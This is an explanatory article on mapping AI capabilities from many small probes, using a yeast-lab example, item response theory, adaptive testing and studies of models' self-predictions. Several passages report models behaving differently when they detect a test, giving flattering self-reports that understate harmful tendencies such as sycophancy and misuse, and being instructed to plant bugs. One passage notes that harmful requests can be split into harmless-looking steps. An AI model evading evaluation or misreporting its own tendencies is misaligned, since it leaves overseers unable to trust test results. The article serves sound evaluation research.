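# Mapping an AI system's capabilities from many small queries

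## What is a capability map, and why build one from small queries?

A capability map is an evaluator's overall picture of what an AI system can do, cannot do and will not do. To build one, the evaluator asks the system many narrow questions, scores each answer, and infers the abilities that would explain the pattern of passes and failures. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The statistical methods come largely from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to judge what a pupil knows from an hour of questions.

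Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system could run a three-month laboratory project growing yeast at different temperatures, including the measuring, record-keeping and rescheduling. She gives the system small tasks instead of the whole project. She asks it to convert some units, answer a question about a written protocol, find a mistake in another protocol, and draw up a schedule for a shared incubator. Each task is a probe, a small query that tests something narrow and has an answer she can score.

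A probe can be a scenario rather than an exam question. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a program that queries a simulated household robot. A typical query sets out a scene (a robot, a soda can, a plate and a bowl at a table), gives the robot a rule to follow, and asks what will happen. The program uses each reply to rule out candidate descriptions of the robot, ideally until only one remains. That description lists the conditions each of the robot's capabilities requires and the effects it has.

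The numerical part of a capability map is the ability profile, an estimated level for each of several abilities. A well-developed example is ADeLe, a method introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). According to Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, the team rates how much each task demands of each of 18 abilities, from 0 to 5. Basic arithmetic rates low on quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof rates high. A model's score on an ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. By comparing profiles with the demands of new tasks, the team predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, both released in 2024. This is good evidence that a profile carries over to unfamiliar benchmark questions, but weaker evidence that it carries over to three months of work on yeast.

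Besides these numbers, a map records what the system refused and what nobody has tested. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) includes a system's biases and robustness in its profile alongside its capability levels, and shows that systems with similar overall scores can have very different profiles. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) separates observations from predictions in the profiles it publishes, and states the uncertainty. The separation matters because an observation such as "it converted these units" is much better supported than a prediction such as "it could probably run the project."

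An evaluation battery is a fixed, documented set of tests that evaluators give under a specified protocol, usually to support a decision such as a release. For example, the battery behind ADeLe has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. A capability map is a conclusion drawn from probes, and a battery can supply those probes. An evaluator can also improvise them, choosing each one based on the last answer. This makes the map quick to start but hard for anyone else to check.

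### Capability, performance and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do, which may differ from its performance on a particular test. Cognitive scientists have long been concerned with this gap, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who test machines have neglected it. He gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea the toys would fall. Psychologists who suspected poor motor control showed infants puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, and the infants stared longer at those objects. They knew that unsupported objects fall, but lacked the motor control to show it. Removing such an obstacle doesn't always reveal a hidden capability, though. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language, which doesn't require a human vocal tract, and he still failed to acquire its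 grammar.

A system may fail the question about the yeast protocol only because it got the answer format wrong or received a table as scrambled text. It is just as easy to overrate a system that passes because it memorised the answer. *Just aware enough* (2026) therefore requires reliability, which separates an ability from an isolated success, and evidence that the success was not a coincidence.

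Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats this distinction as the most basic one in AI evaluation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but biased about gender or age. It allocates staff poorly when those factors are present, although it can find the best allocation when they are absent. A test of its allocations alone would therefore understate its ability.

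Capabilities and propensities also differ mathematically. As a capability increases, the chance of success rises or stays level. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. A system between those extremes, such as one that goes by the averages, takes the 50% chance of $30, which is the best option. So the statistical model for a propensity has a lower and an upper limit between which success is likely, while the model for a capability has a single threshold.

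Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since released rubrics and test items for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. One of them, ultracrepidarianism, is the tendency to answer as an expert without the necessary information. This bears directly on laboratory work, where a system strongly inclined this way might fill in a missing yeast measurement with a plausible number.

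Researchers do not agree on what a capability is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat it as a latent property, one that is not directly observed but explains success across many tasks. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. If a better prompt lets the system pass the schedule probe after failing it, the first definition implies that the prompt revealed an existing ability, while the second implies that the system has different capabilities under the two prompts. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations in an explicit theory of capability, adds that scores from different theories are not directly comparable. For example, an average score and an estimate of mastered skills measure different things.

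Anyone who builds a map from small queries has to accept something like the latent view, because the map is meant to predict performance on tasks that nobody has run. Each entry should still record the test protocol. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details that define the subject of a test, including the system's version, the means of access, the settings, the tools and the token budget (a cap on how much text the system may process). An entry such as "can plan a schedule" is incomplete without these details.

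### Why not take the direct route?

Two obvious ways to find out whether an AI system can do something are to ask it, or to give it the task and watch what it does. Testing for a dangerous ability the second way means asking the system to do the dangerous thing.

Asking a system what it can do takes little effort, but systems' reports about their own abilities are unreliable, so the answer is at best a hint about where to probe.

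Setting the task itself gives the best evidence, when it works. The main problem for the yeast project is that one attempt would take three months, a technician, and an expert to judge the outcome, and would yield only a single success or failure. A failure also wouldn't show the evaluator what went wrong. Burden and colleagues describe an agent that must fetch a reward from behind a wall. If it fails, it may not understand that a hidden object still exists, it may have forgotten which wall to go to, or it may be unable to steer. Separate tests of memory and steering would narrow down the cause in a way that repeating the task would not.

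Dangerous tasks bring further obstacles. Developers train systems to refuse them, and a refusal is evidence about the safeguards but weak evidence about whether the system could do the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize existing propensity tests for often mixing up tendency, ability and refusal. The test materials are also hazardous. To mark the answers, the evaluator needs a key that contains the dangerous knowledge, and she has to keep both the key and the system's outputs from leaking.

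A developer can test a version of its model without the safeguards or examine the model's internals. Outsiders often have only black-box access, which means they can only send queries and read outputs. Small harmless queries require no more access than that. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence*, for instance, draws its behavioural evidence from a model's ordinary query interface.

These are reasons of convenience, safety and access, and they don't make the indirect evidence any stronger. Instead of observing the system do a whole task, the evaluator has to infer whether it could from how it does on the parts. If the concern is danger, she also has to infer whether it could do a harmful task from its answers to harmless questions.

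### Four probes and a yeast project

She starts with units because much of the project depends on them. A system that confuses micrograms with milligrams will spoil every later step. But she would expect almost any current model to correctly express 250 micrograms per millilitre in grams per litre (the answer is 0.25), so only a failure would change her estimate much. A table that mixes several units would be a more useful probe.

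For the reading probe, she asks what temperature the growth medium must reach before the yeast goes in. The answer is in a footnote on the second page. A correct answer shows that the system can find and use an instruction in a document it is given. If the system failed, she would retype the footnote into the main text and ask again, to see whether the layout caused the failure.

Next she plants an error in a protocol, so that the text calls for 10 millilitres of sugar solution and the table calls for 100. To find it, the system must read carefully and also compare one part of the document with another, which the reading probe did not require. If the system fails here after passing the reading probe, poor reading is a less likely explanation. The request "Find the mistake in this protocol" tests whether the system can find an error when told there is one, but in a real project nobody will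 tell it. To learn whether the system tends to check on its own, she has to give it the faulty protocol with some other request, such as listing the supplies to order, and see whether it mentions the discrepancy.

The schedule must cover three temperatures with one incubator, four-day runs and no technician at weekends. A few lines of code can check whether the proposed plan breaks any of these constraints. A pass shows that the system can satisfy several constraints given together.

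Suppose it passes all four. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partly present, or robustly present in a model. Four passes make it unlikely that the component skills are absent, but they don't show that any of them is robust. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of ten tasks, each attempted four times. In one setting, the model solves nine of the tasks on every attempt. In another, it solves the same nine on some attempts but not all. A supervisor could leave the model alone with those nine tasks only in the first setting. An evaluator who asks each probe only once cannot tell the two settings apart.

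No probe lasted more than a few minutes, either, so she still doesn't know whether the system would remember in week nine that a batch from week two went bad, or rebuild the schedule when the incubator breaks. She also doesn't know whether she chose the right four skills. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a more careful procedure, which it says underlies most tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators first draw a graph of the capabilities that the outcome would require, then set tasks for them, turn the results into probabilities and combine these into one figure, which leaves out any skill missing from the graph. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour, so even a clean set of results may not hold outside the test.

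The closest published work to the yeast example is *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). The paper first simulates 20 agents with known abilities to test whether its method can recover those abilities from their answers. It then estimates profiles for a range of current systems and combines them with the requirements of various jobs to score each system's suitability for each work activity. Simulation is a sensible check on the arithmetic, but the simulated agents follow the statistical model by construction. The suitability scores for real systems remain predictions until the systems are observed doing the work.

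### Who makes these maps

Carro and colleagues note that developers and regulators run capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Companies also run them to learn whether it can take over particular tasks. Government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute test models too, as do outside auditors, who often have much less access than the developer. Ordinary users test systems informally. After fifty chats about recipes, spreadsheets and a child's homework, a person has a firm impression of what the system is good at, even though they didn't plan the chats as tests and scored few of the answers.

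Measuring an ability differs from obtaining harmful content because the evaluator already has the answer. She knows, for example, that 250 micrograms per millilitre is 0.25 grams per litre, so she wants only the score and can throw the output away. Someone after harmful content wants the output because he lacks it. The two can still look alike to the system. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of that name, notes that users can split a harmful request into smaller steps. Each step may look harmless, so accumulated queries can serve misuse as well as measurement.

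## Why not ask the system what it can do?

The evaluator planning the yeast project could skip the probes and ask the system how likely it is to schedule the incubator correctly. Asking takes almost no effort and requires no answer key, and she can ask about tasks that would take months to run. Researchers have tested whether such predictions are accurate by collecting them and then giving systems the tasks.

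Researchers check a system's predictions of its own success for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well the stated chances match the results. A well-calibrated system solves about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, and if it solves far fewer, it is overconfident. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate the tasks the system can do from those it can't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

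Suppose a system solves half its tasks. It predicts a 95% chance of success on every task it goes on to solve and a 90% chance on every task it goes on to fail. It is badly overconfident, but an evaluator who has noticed the pattern can tell exactly which tasks it will solve. Another system also solves half its tasks but predicts a 50% chance of success on all of them. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't help the evaluator tell which tasks it will solve. For someone mapping capabilities, poor discrimination is therefore a more serious fault than poor calibration.

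### Predictions compared with results

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. The researchers told the models not to solve the problem yet, and warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart. The Claude family was the exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the tasks apart, but most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

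The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a model that reasons before replying could solve the whole task and then report on its solution instead of making a prediction. People don't normally use reasoning models this way, so the researchers also ran ten models on 499 multi-step software-repair tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new estimate after every one.

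Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models saw more of the task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

In a third experiment, the models' estimates of their own chance of success predicted their decisions. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The models accepted a contract fairly consistently when their stated chance of success was above some threshold. But their average estimate stayed above 50%, even though they were failing half the time. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5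 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they had become more cautious; they had hardly improved at telling which tasks they could do.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for newer models on 100 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the repair and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy made its estimate either before the repair, using the task description and the existing code, or afterwards, when it could see the finished repair.

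| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the repair | AUROC before the repair | AUROC after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates are 34 to 55 percentage points too high, and the AUROCs after the repair are fairly close to what random guessing would give. In all three models, estimates made before the repair were slightly better at separating successes from failures, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one task, on a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly named the main risk, that it didn't know the exact name of an option in the browser engine. It raised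 its estimate to 82% after seeing the repair, which failed.

They also collected estimates partway through the work, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the opposite of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The set-up may explain some of this drop, because a separate copy was reading the record of the work and the prompt listed signs of confusion to look for. The drop did little to show which repairs would succeed, since confidence fell about as much on those that succeeded as on those that failed.

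Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates equally on good and bad repairs, so it didn't help distinguish them. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit the known results reduced the typical gap between the stated chance of success and the actual success rate to about 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug-hunting prompt. However, rescaling requires a set of scored tasks.

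Results are somewhat better for knowledge. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, replicates earlier evidence that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and act on it. How well they do this varies between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A system could predict its results better than chance without knowing anything about itself, for example by recognising that a task is hard for any AI system. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed the study in *Strangers to Themselves* to separate self-knowledge from this general knowledge of task difficulty. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations. Most of the evaluations measure propensities, such as giving way under pressure or misusing a tool, and one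 measures capability across academic subjects.

In their test of sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushes back. They then asked the model to predict that rate, and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the measured rates perfectly, and 0 would mean that they carried no information about them. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, so its predictions couldn't be used to identify the subjects where it was more likely to do so.

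Across all nine evaluations, the average correlation was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28. The average of what other models predicted about themselves reached 0.35. Each model's predictions also fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The researchers therefore call self-reports generic, meaning that a model asked about itself mostly describes how AI assistants behave. The measured behaviour of the other models, which doesn't involve asking the model anything, was the best predictor on average, at 0.53.

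The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than those of the smaller models in the study, although the comparison covers only four evaluations and can't rule out a small improvement.

Asking about "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below their estimate for AI agents in general. On the capability test, they rated themselves higher than agents in general. An evaluator who relied on these answers would tend to overrate the system's skill and underrate its harmful tendencies.

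This is weaker evidence about capabilities than about propensities. The same academic subjects tend to be hard for different models, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation on the capability test is specific to a particular model, so self-reports had almost nothing model-specific to predict. On tests of whether an agent follows the policies it was given, the model-specific share reaches about 97%, and self-reports still failed, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08 on the two evaluations.

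Training may supply only part of the missing self-knowledge. The researchers used 30,000 examples to train four models to predict properties of their own next answers, such as the second word. On new kinds of question, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen model's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between self-reports and measured tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. So a system might learn to predict whether it will get a particular unit conversion right without learning how often it gets conversions wrong.

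Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. While a model processes a prompt, information about its coming answer is already present in the computation, and training only has to teach the model to report it. A general tendency is a rate over many prompts, so no single computation contains it. They also trained models directly on records of the models' own rates, which improved predictions of those rates. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so a trained model was partly describing its behaviour before the training.

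### Many follow-up questions instead of one

Asking a system only for its confidence may miss other useful information it could provide. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models about more than confidence, including how much effort a task would take and whether they had the ability to do it. Across 38 tasks, the answers about effort and ability predicted success better than stated confidence did, especially for open-source models and harder tasks.

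Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, take this much further. After the model answers a question, they put about 50 short yes/no questions to it, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" They ignore whether the replies are true. What they record is the probability the model assigns to "yes" each time:

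*zⱼ* = P(yes | *x* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *qⱼ*)

Here *x* is the original question, *a* is the model's answer, *qⱼ* is the *j*-th follow-up question, and ⊕ means joining the texts together. The probabilities form a list of numbers, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z_d*), to which the researchers add a few direct measures of confidence. A linear classifier gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a chance that the answer was right:

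P(*a* is right) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w_d z_d*)

The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

The marking makes unreliable replies useful. Suppose that, when asked whether it can explain its answer, a model outputs "yes" with probability 0.97 if the answer is right and 0.92 if it is wrong. The reply is worthless at face value because it is nearly always "yes", but the classifier can still use the difference of 0.05. If "yes" to some question is more likely when the answer is wrong, the classifier gives it a negative weight, so a misleading reply also becomes evidence.

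Combining many replies also averages out their errors. If 51 independent signals were each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A model's replies to fifty questions about the same answer are far from independent, so the gain is smaller. With a small Llama 3 model on a reading-comprehension test, Sam and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.90 using five to ten follow-up questions and 0.95 using all fifty.

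The results vary widely by model and task. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on factual questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for asking the model one question about its confidence after it answered. For GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.55. But for GPT-4o-mini on the factual questions, the method did no better than the single question, with an AUROC of 0.68. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 across five models. The method often beat classifiers that read the model's internals, though those classifiers did much better on a hate-speech test. All the models in the study are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

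The follow-up text doesn't have to be a question about the answer. Unrelated sentences also drew out useful information, although less of it, so the method probably doesn't rely on the model's knowledge of itself. The replies seem to be a statistical trace of how the model processed the question, and they also differ between models. The same lists of numbers could be used to distinguish almost perfectly between models of different sizes, and between GPT-4o-mini in its normal state and the same model instructed to plant bugs in code.

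An evaluator with black-box access may not see the probabilities. She can estimate them by asking each question repeatedly and counting the yeses. In a test with GPT-3.5, using these estimates lowered AUROC by less than two points. With *n* marked answers and *k* repetitions, the error in the weights is on the order of 1/√*n* + √*n*/*k*, so she has to repeat the questions more often if she marks more answers.

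### What self-reports can add to a map

The easiest use of the system's estimates is deciding where to probe. The yeast evaluator could ask for estimates on 200 candidate tasks and start with those the system seems least sure about. She shouldn't expect much from this ordering, because an AUROC of 0.62 means that the system ranks a task it can do above one it can't 62% of the time.

Follow-up questions could be more useful where marking is expensive. Suppose she has 2,000 answers about yeast protocols and can afford an expert to mark 300. She could train a classifier on those and use it to estimate how many of the rest are right. Sam and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set of factual questions carried over to another with an AUROC of 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other, but the tasks were similar. A classifier trained on short answers has no examples of three-month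 projects succeeding or failing, and she would need to mark some of the remaining answers herself to find out whether it still worked.

Self-reports are least useful for dangerous abilities, even from a system that isn't concealing anything. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of misuse under pressure, models almost uniformly denied that they would do it and understated their rates by an average of 42 percentage points. If direct testing is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general.

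All of these uses still need scored probes, because only the probes show how far to trust the system's reports. If the system reports a 90% chance that it can rebuild the schedule after the incubator breaks, and nobody has tested this, the map should list the ability as untested and record the 90% separately as the system's own estimate.

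## How do many small answers add up to a measurement of one ability?

Suppose the yeast evaluator scores 40 unit-conversion probes and the system passes 30. The 75% score depends on her choice of probes as well as on the system, because the same system might have passed 38 out of 40 easier conversions. She also can't fairly compare this score with another system's score on different probes.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, addresses both problems by putting each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability on the same scale. In these models, each probe is an item.

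### The two-parameter model

A widely used version gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. With *a* = 1.5, a system one unit above the item's difficulty passes 82% of the time and a system one unit below passes 18% of the time. With *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of which system took the item.

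The scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers often set the average ability of a group of models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's average. An evaluator can't tell from that number alone which conversions the system can do.

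She has to estimate θ from the answers. Suppose three items with *a* = 1.5 have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and the system fails only the hardest. If θ were 0, the probability of this result would be 0.82 × 0.50 × 0.82, or 0.33. If θ were 2, it would be 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.18, or 0.17. The probability peaks at 0.42 when θ is about 0.6, so she takes 0.6 as her estimate. If the system had passed all three, the probability would keep rising with θ, and no value would be the best estimate. Evaluators therefore usually add a prior, an assumption that very high and very low abilities are rare.

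In the two-parameter model, if two systems answer the same items, their ability estimates depend only on the total discrimination of the items each one passed. Passing a hard item then counts no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination, though people often explain the method as if it did. Difficulty matters when the systems answer different items.

Hard items can still separate systems with equal scores if those items also discriminate better. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the 1.2 estimate did better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating.

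### Where the item parameters come from

The evaluator needs values of *a* and *b* before she can estimate θ. These usually come from calibration, in which researchers give the items to many earlier models and record the answers in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. They then look for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the whole table. An item that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty. An item that strong and weak models pass about equally often gets a low discrimination.

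Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks using the published answers of 102 models. For each new model, they held the difficulty and discrimination of every question fixed and estimated only the model's ability, θ. A short test can work because those question parameters are already known. Forty answers from one system can determine its ability, but they could not also determine 40 difficulties and 40 discriminations.

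### How much one probe is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer is expected to locate θ. In the two-parameter model it is

*I* = *a*²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. A conversion that almost every system gets right, or almost every system gets wrong, is therefore of little use as a probe.

For a system with θ = 0 and items with *a* = 1.5, an item of difficulty 0 has P = 0.5, so its information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. An item of difficulty 3 has P = 0.011 and information of only 0.024, so the well-matched item provides about 23 times as much information.

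Information adds up across independent answers, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total:

SE = 1 / √(*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *Iₙ*)

Twenty matched probes have a total information of 11.25, which gives a standard error of 0.30. Halving the error takes four times as much information, so the evaluator would need 80 probes to reach 0.15. With 20 of the badly matched probes, the standard error would be about 1.4, which is larger than the standard deviation of ability among the calibration models.

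Even a standard error of 0.30 is fairly coarse, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 either side of the estimate. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve, an interval centred on the average covers the middle 44% of models. With 80 probes, it still covers about 23%. Less discriminating items make this worse because the formula squares discrimination. At *a* = 0.75, the evaluator would need 80 matched probes just to reach 0.30.

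### Choosing the next probe

The evaluator can't match the probes to the system's ability in advance, because the ability is what she is trying to find out. Adaptive testing solves this by improving the match as the answers come in:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of θ, usually 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate and choose the item with the most.
3. Ask the item and score the answer.
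4. Update the estimate and its standard error using all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the standard error has reached the target or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose every conversion probe has *a* = 1.5 and the evaluator starts with a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. She gives the system a probe of difficulty 0 and it passes, which raises the estimate to about 0.5. She then gives it a probe of difficulty 0.5 and it fails, which lowers the estimate to about 0.1. The changes get smaller as the answers accumulate.

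*Position*, the paper on grounding evaluations in a theory of capability, adds a step in which the model answers each chosen item in several wordings and the average result updates the estimate. The standard statistical models treat errors as random noise, but an AI system's errors can depend systematically on the phrasing. In tests of seven small open models on eight tasks, accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over 20 variants by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction depending on the model and task. On a causal-judgement task, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower with the variants. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences on a film-recommendation task were mostly smaller, at up to about 8 points.

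The method then multiplies each item's information by the number of wordings, as though each wording gave an independent answer. This probably makes the standard error too small, since a system that can't do a conversion will often fail it in every wording. If the answers to any two wordings had a correlation of 0.5, 20 wordings would give only about as much information as two independent answers. For ordinary accuracy scores on a tight budget, *Position* recommends using a few wordings, at least three, and spending the rest of the budget on more questions. The same advice seems sensible for the yeast probes.

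### What adaptive tests have achieved

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models, each at 61 to 94 points during training. They asked whether an ability estimate from one benchmark could predict a model's rank on another benchmark meant to test the same capability. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual rank, so lower is better.

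| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptively chosen items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen items predicted ranks slightly better than the percentage correct on 500 random ones. Most of the improvement came from replacing the percentage with an ability estimate, and with 500 items all three methods predicted ranks about equally well. Choosing items adaptively helped more by reducing random fluctuation between successive training checkpoints. With 500 items, this fluctuation measured 4.9 for the adaptive method, 10.9 for ability estimates from random items, and 10.2 for the percentage correct.

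The method also avoided mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. A question with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination, so the selection rule rarely picks it.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. One model needed around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed test length would have wasted items early on or been too imprecise midway through.

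Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks on a much larger group, drawn from more than 3,000 models on the same leaderboard. They added a third parameter, *c*, for the chance that a weak model gets the item right anyway:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Guessing makes each answer less informative. If *c* is 0.25, as it is for blind guessing among four options, an item matched to the system's ability carries about 40% less information than one that can't be guessed. The evaluator would need about 33 of these items to get as much information as 20 short-answer items provide.

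Their program, ATLAS, chooses at random among the five most informative items, so that different models don't all get the same few questions. It asks at least 30 items and at most 500. With a target standard error of 0.1, it compared with 100 random items as follows:

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Average error in ability, ATLAS | Average error in ability, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
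| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |

The errors are differences from the ability estimated using the whole benchmark. The 41 items are less than 1% of HellaSwag's 5,600, but the reduction is more modest compared with 100 random items. When Li and colleagues converted the abilities back into percentages of correct answers, the two methods had similar errors, between about 2 and 5 percentage points.

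The stated precision also needs checking. If the standard error were 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08. The errors on TruthfulQA meet this standard, but those on HellaSwag and WinoGrande are about twice as large. An evaluator who relies on the formula alone may therefore stop testing too early, but she could check it by testing a few systems on the whole set of items and comparing the results.

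### Partial credit and repeated attempts

Many useful probes have answers that can be partly right, such as an incubator schedule that might satisfy four of its five constraints. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Its model predicts an average score μ using the same S-shaped curve, and assumes that scores vary around μ with variance *k*μ(1 − μ), where *k* measures how noisy the scoring is. The information in an answer is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/*k*, so the testing procedure hardly changes.

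They tested 21 models on summarisation, translation and other writing or extraction tasks, holding out four models at a time and using the rest for calibration. Ranking each group of four took 87 items in total on average, about 2% of a full evaluation. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It averaged 0.75 for the adaptive method and 0.62 for the same number of random items. Without ties, those figures would mean that about 88% and 81% of pairs were in the right order.

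A fixed set of the most discriminating items did almost as well, with a τ of 0.71, and beat the adaptive method on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. The adaptive method has the advantage of also reporting when it can't separate two models. When its confidence in the order was at least 95%, the order was right 99% of the time. But it called 51% of pairs ties, while the full evaluation found ties in only 26%.

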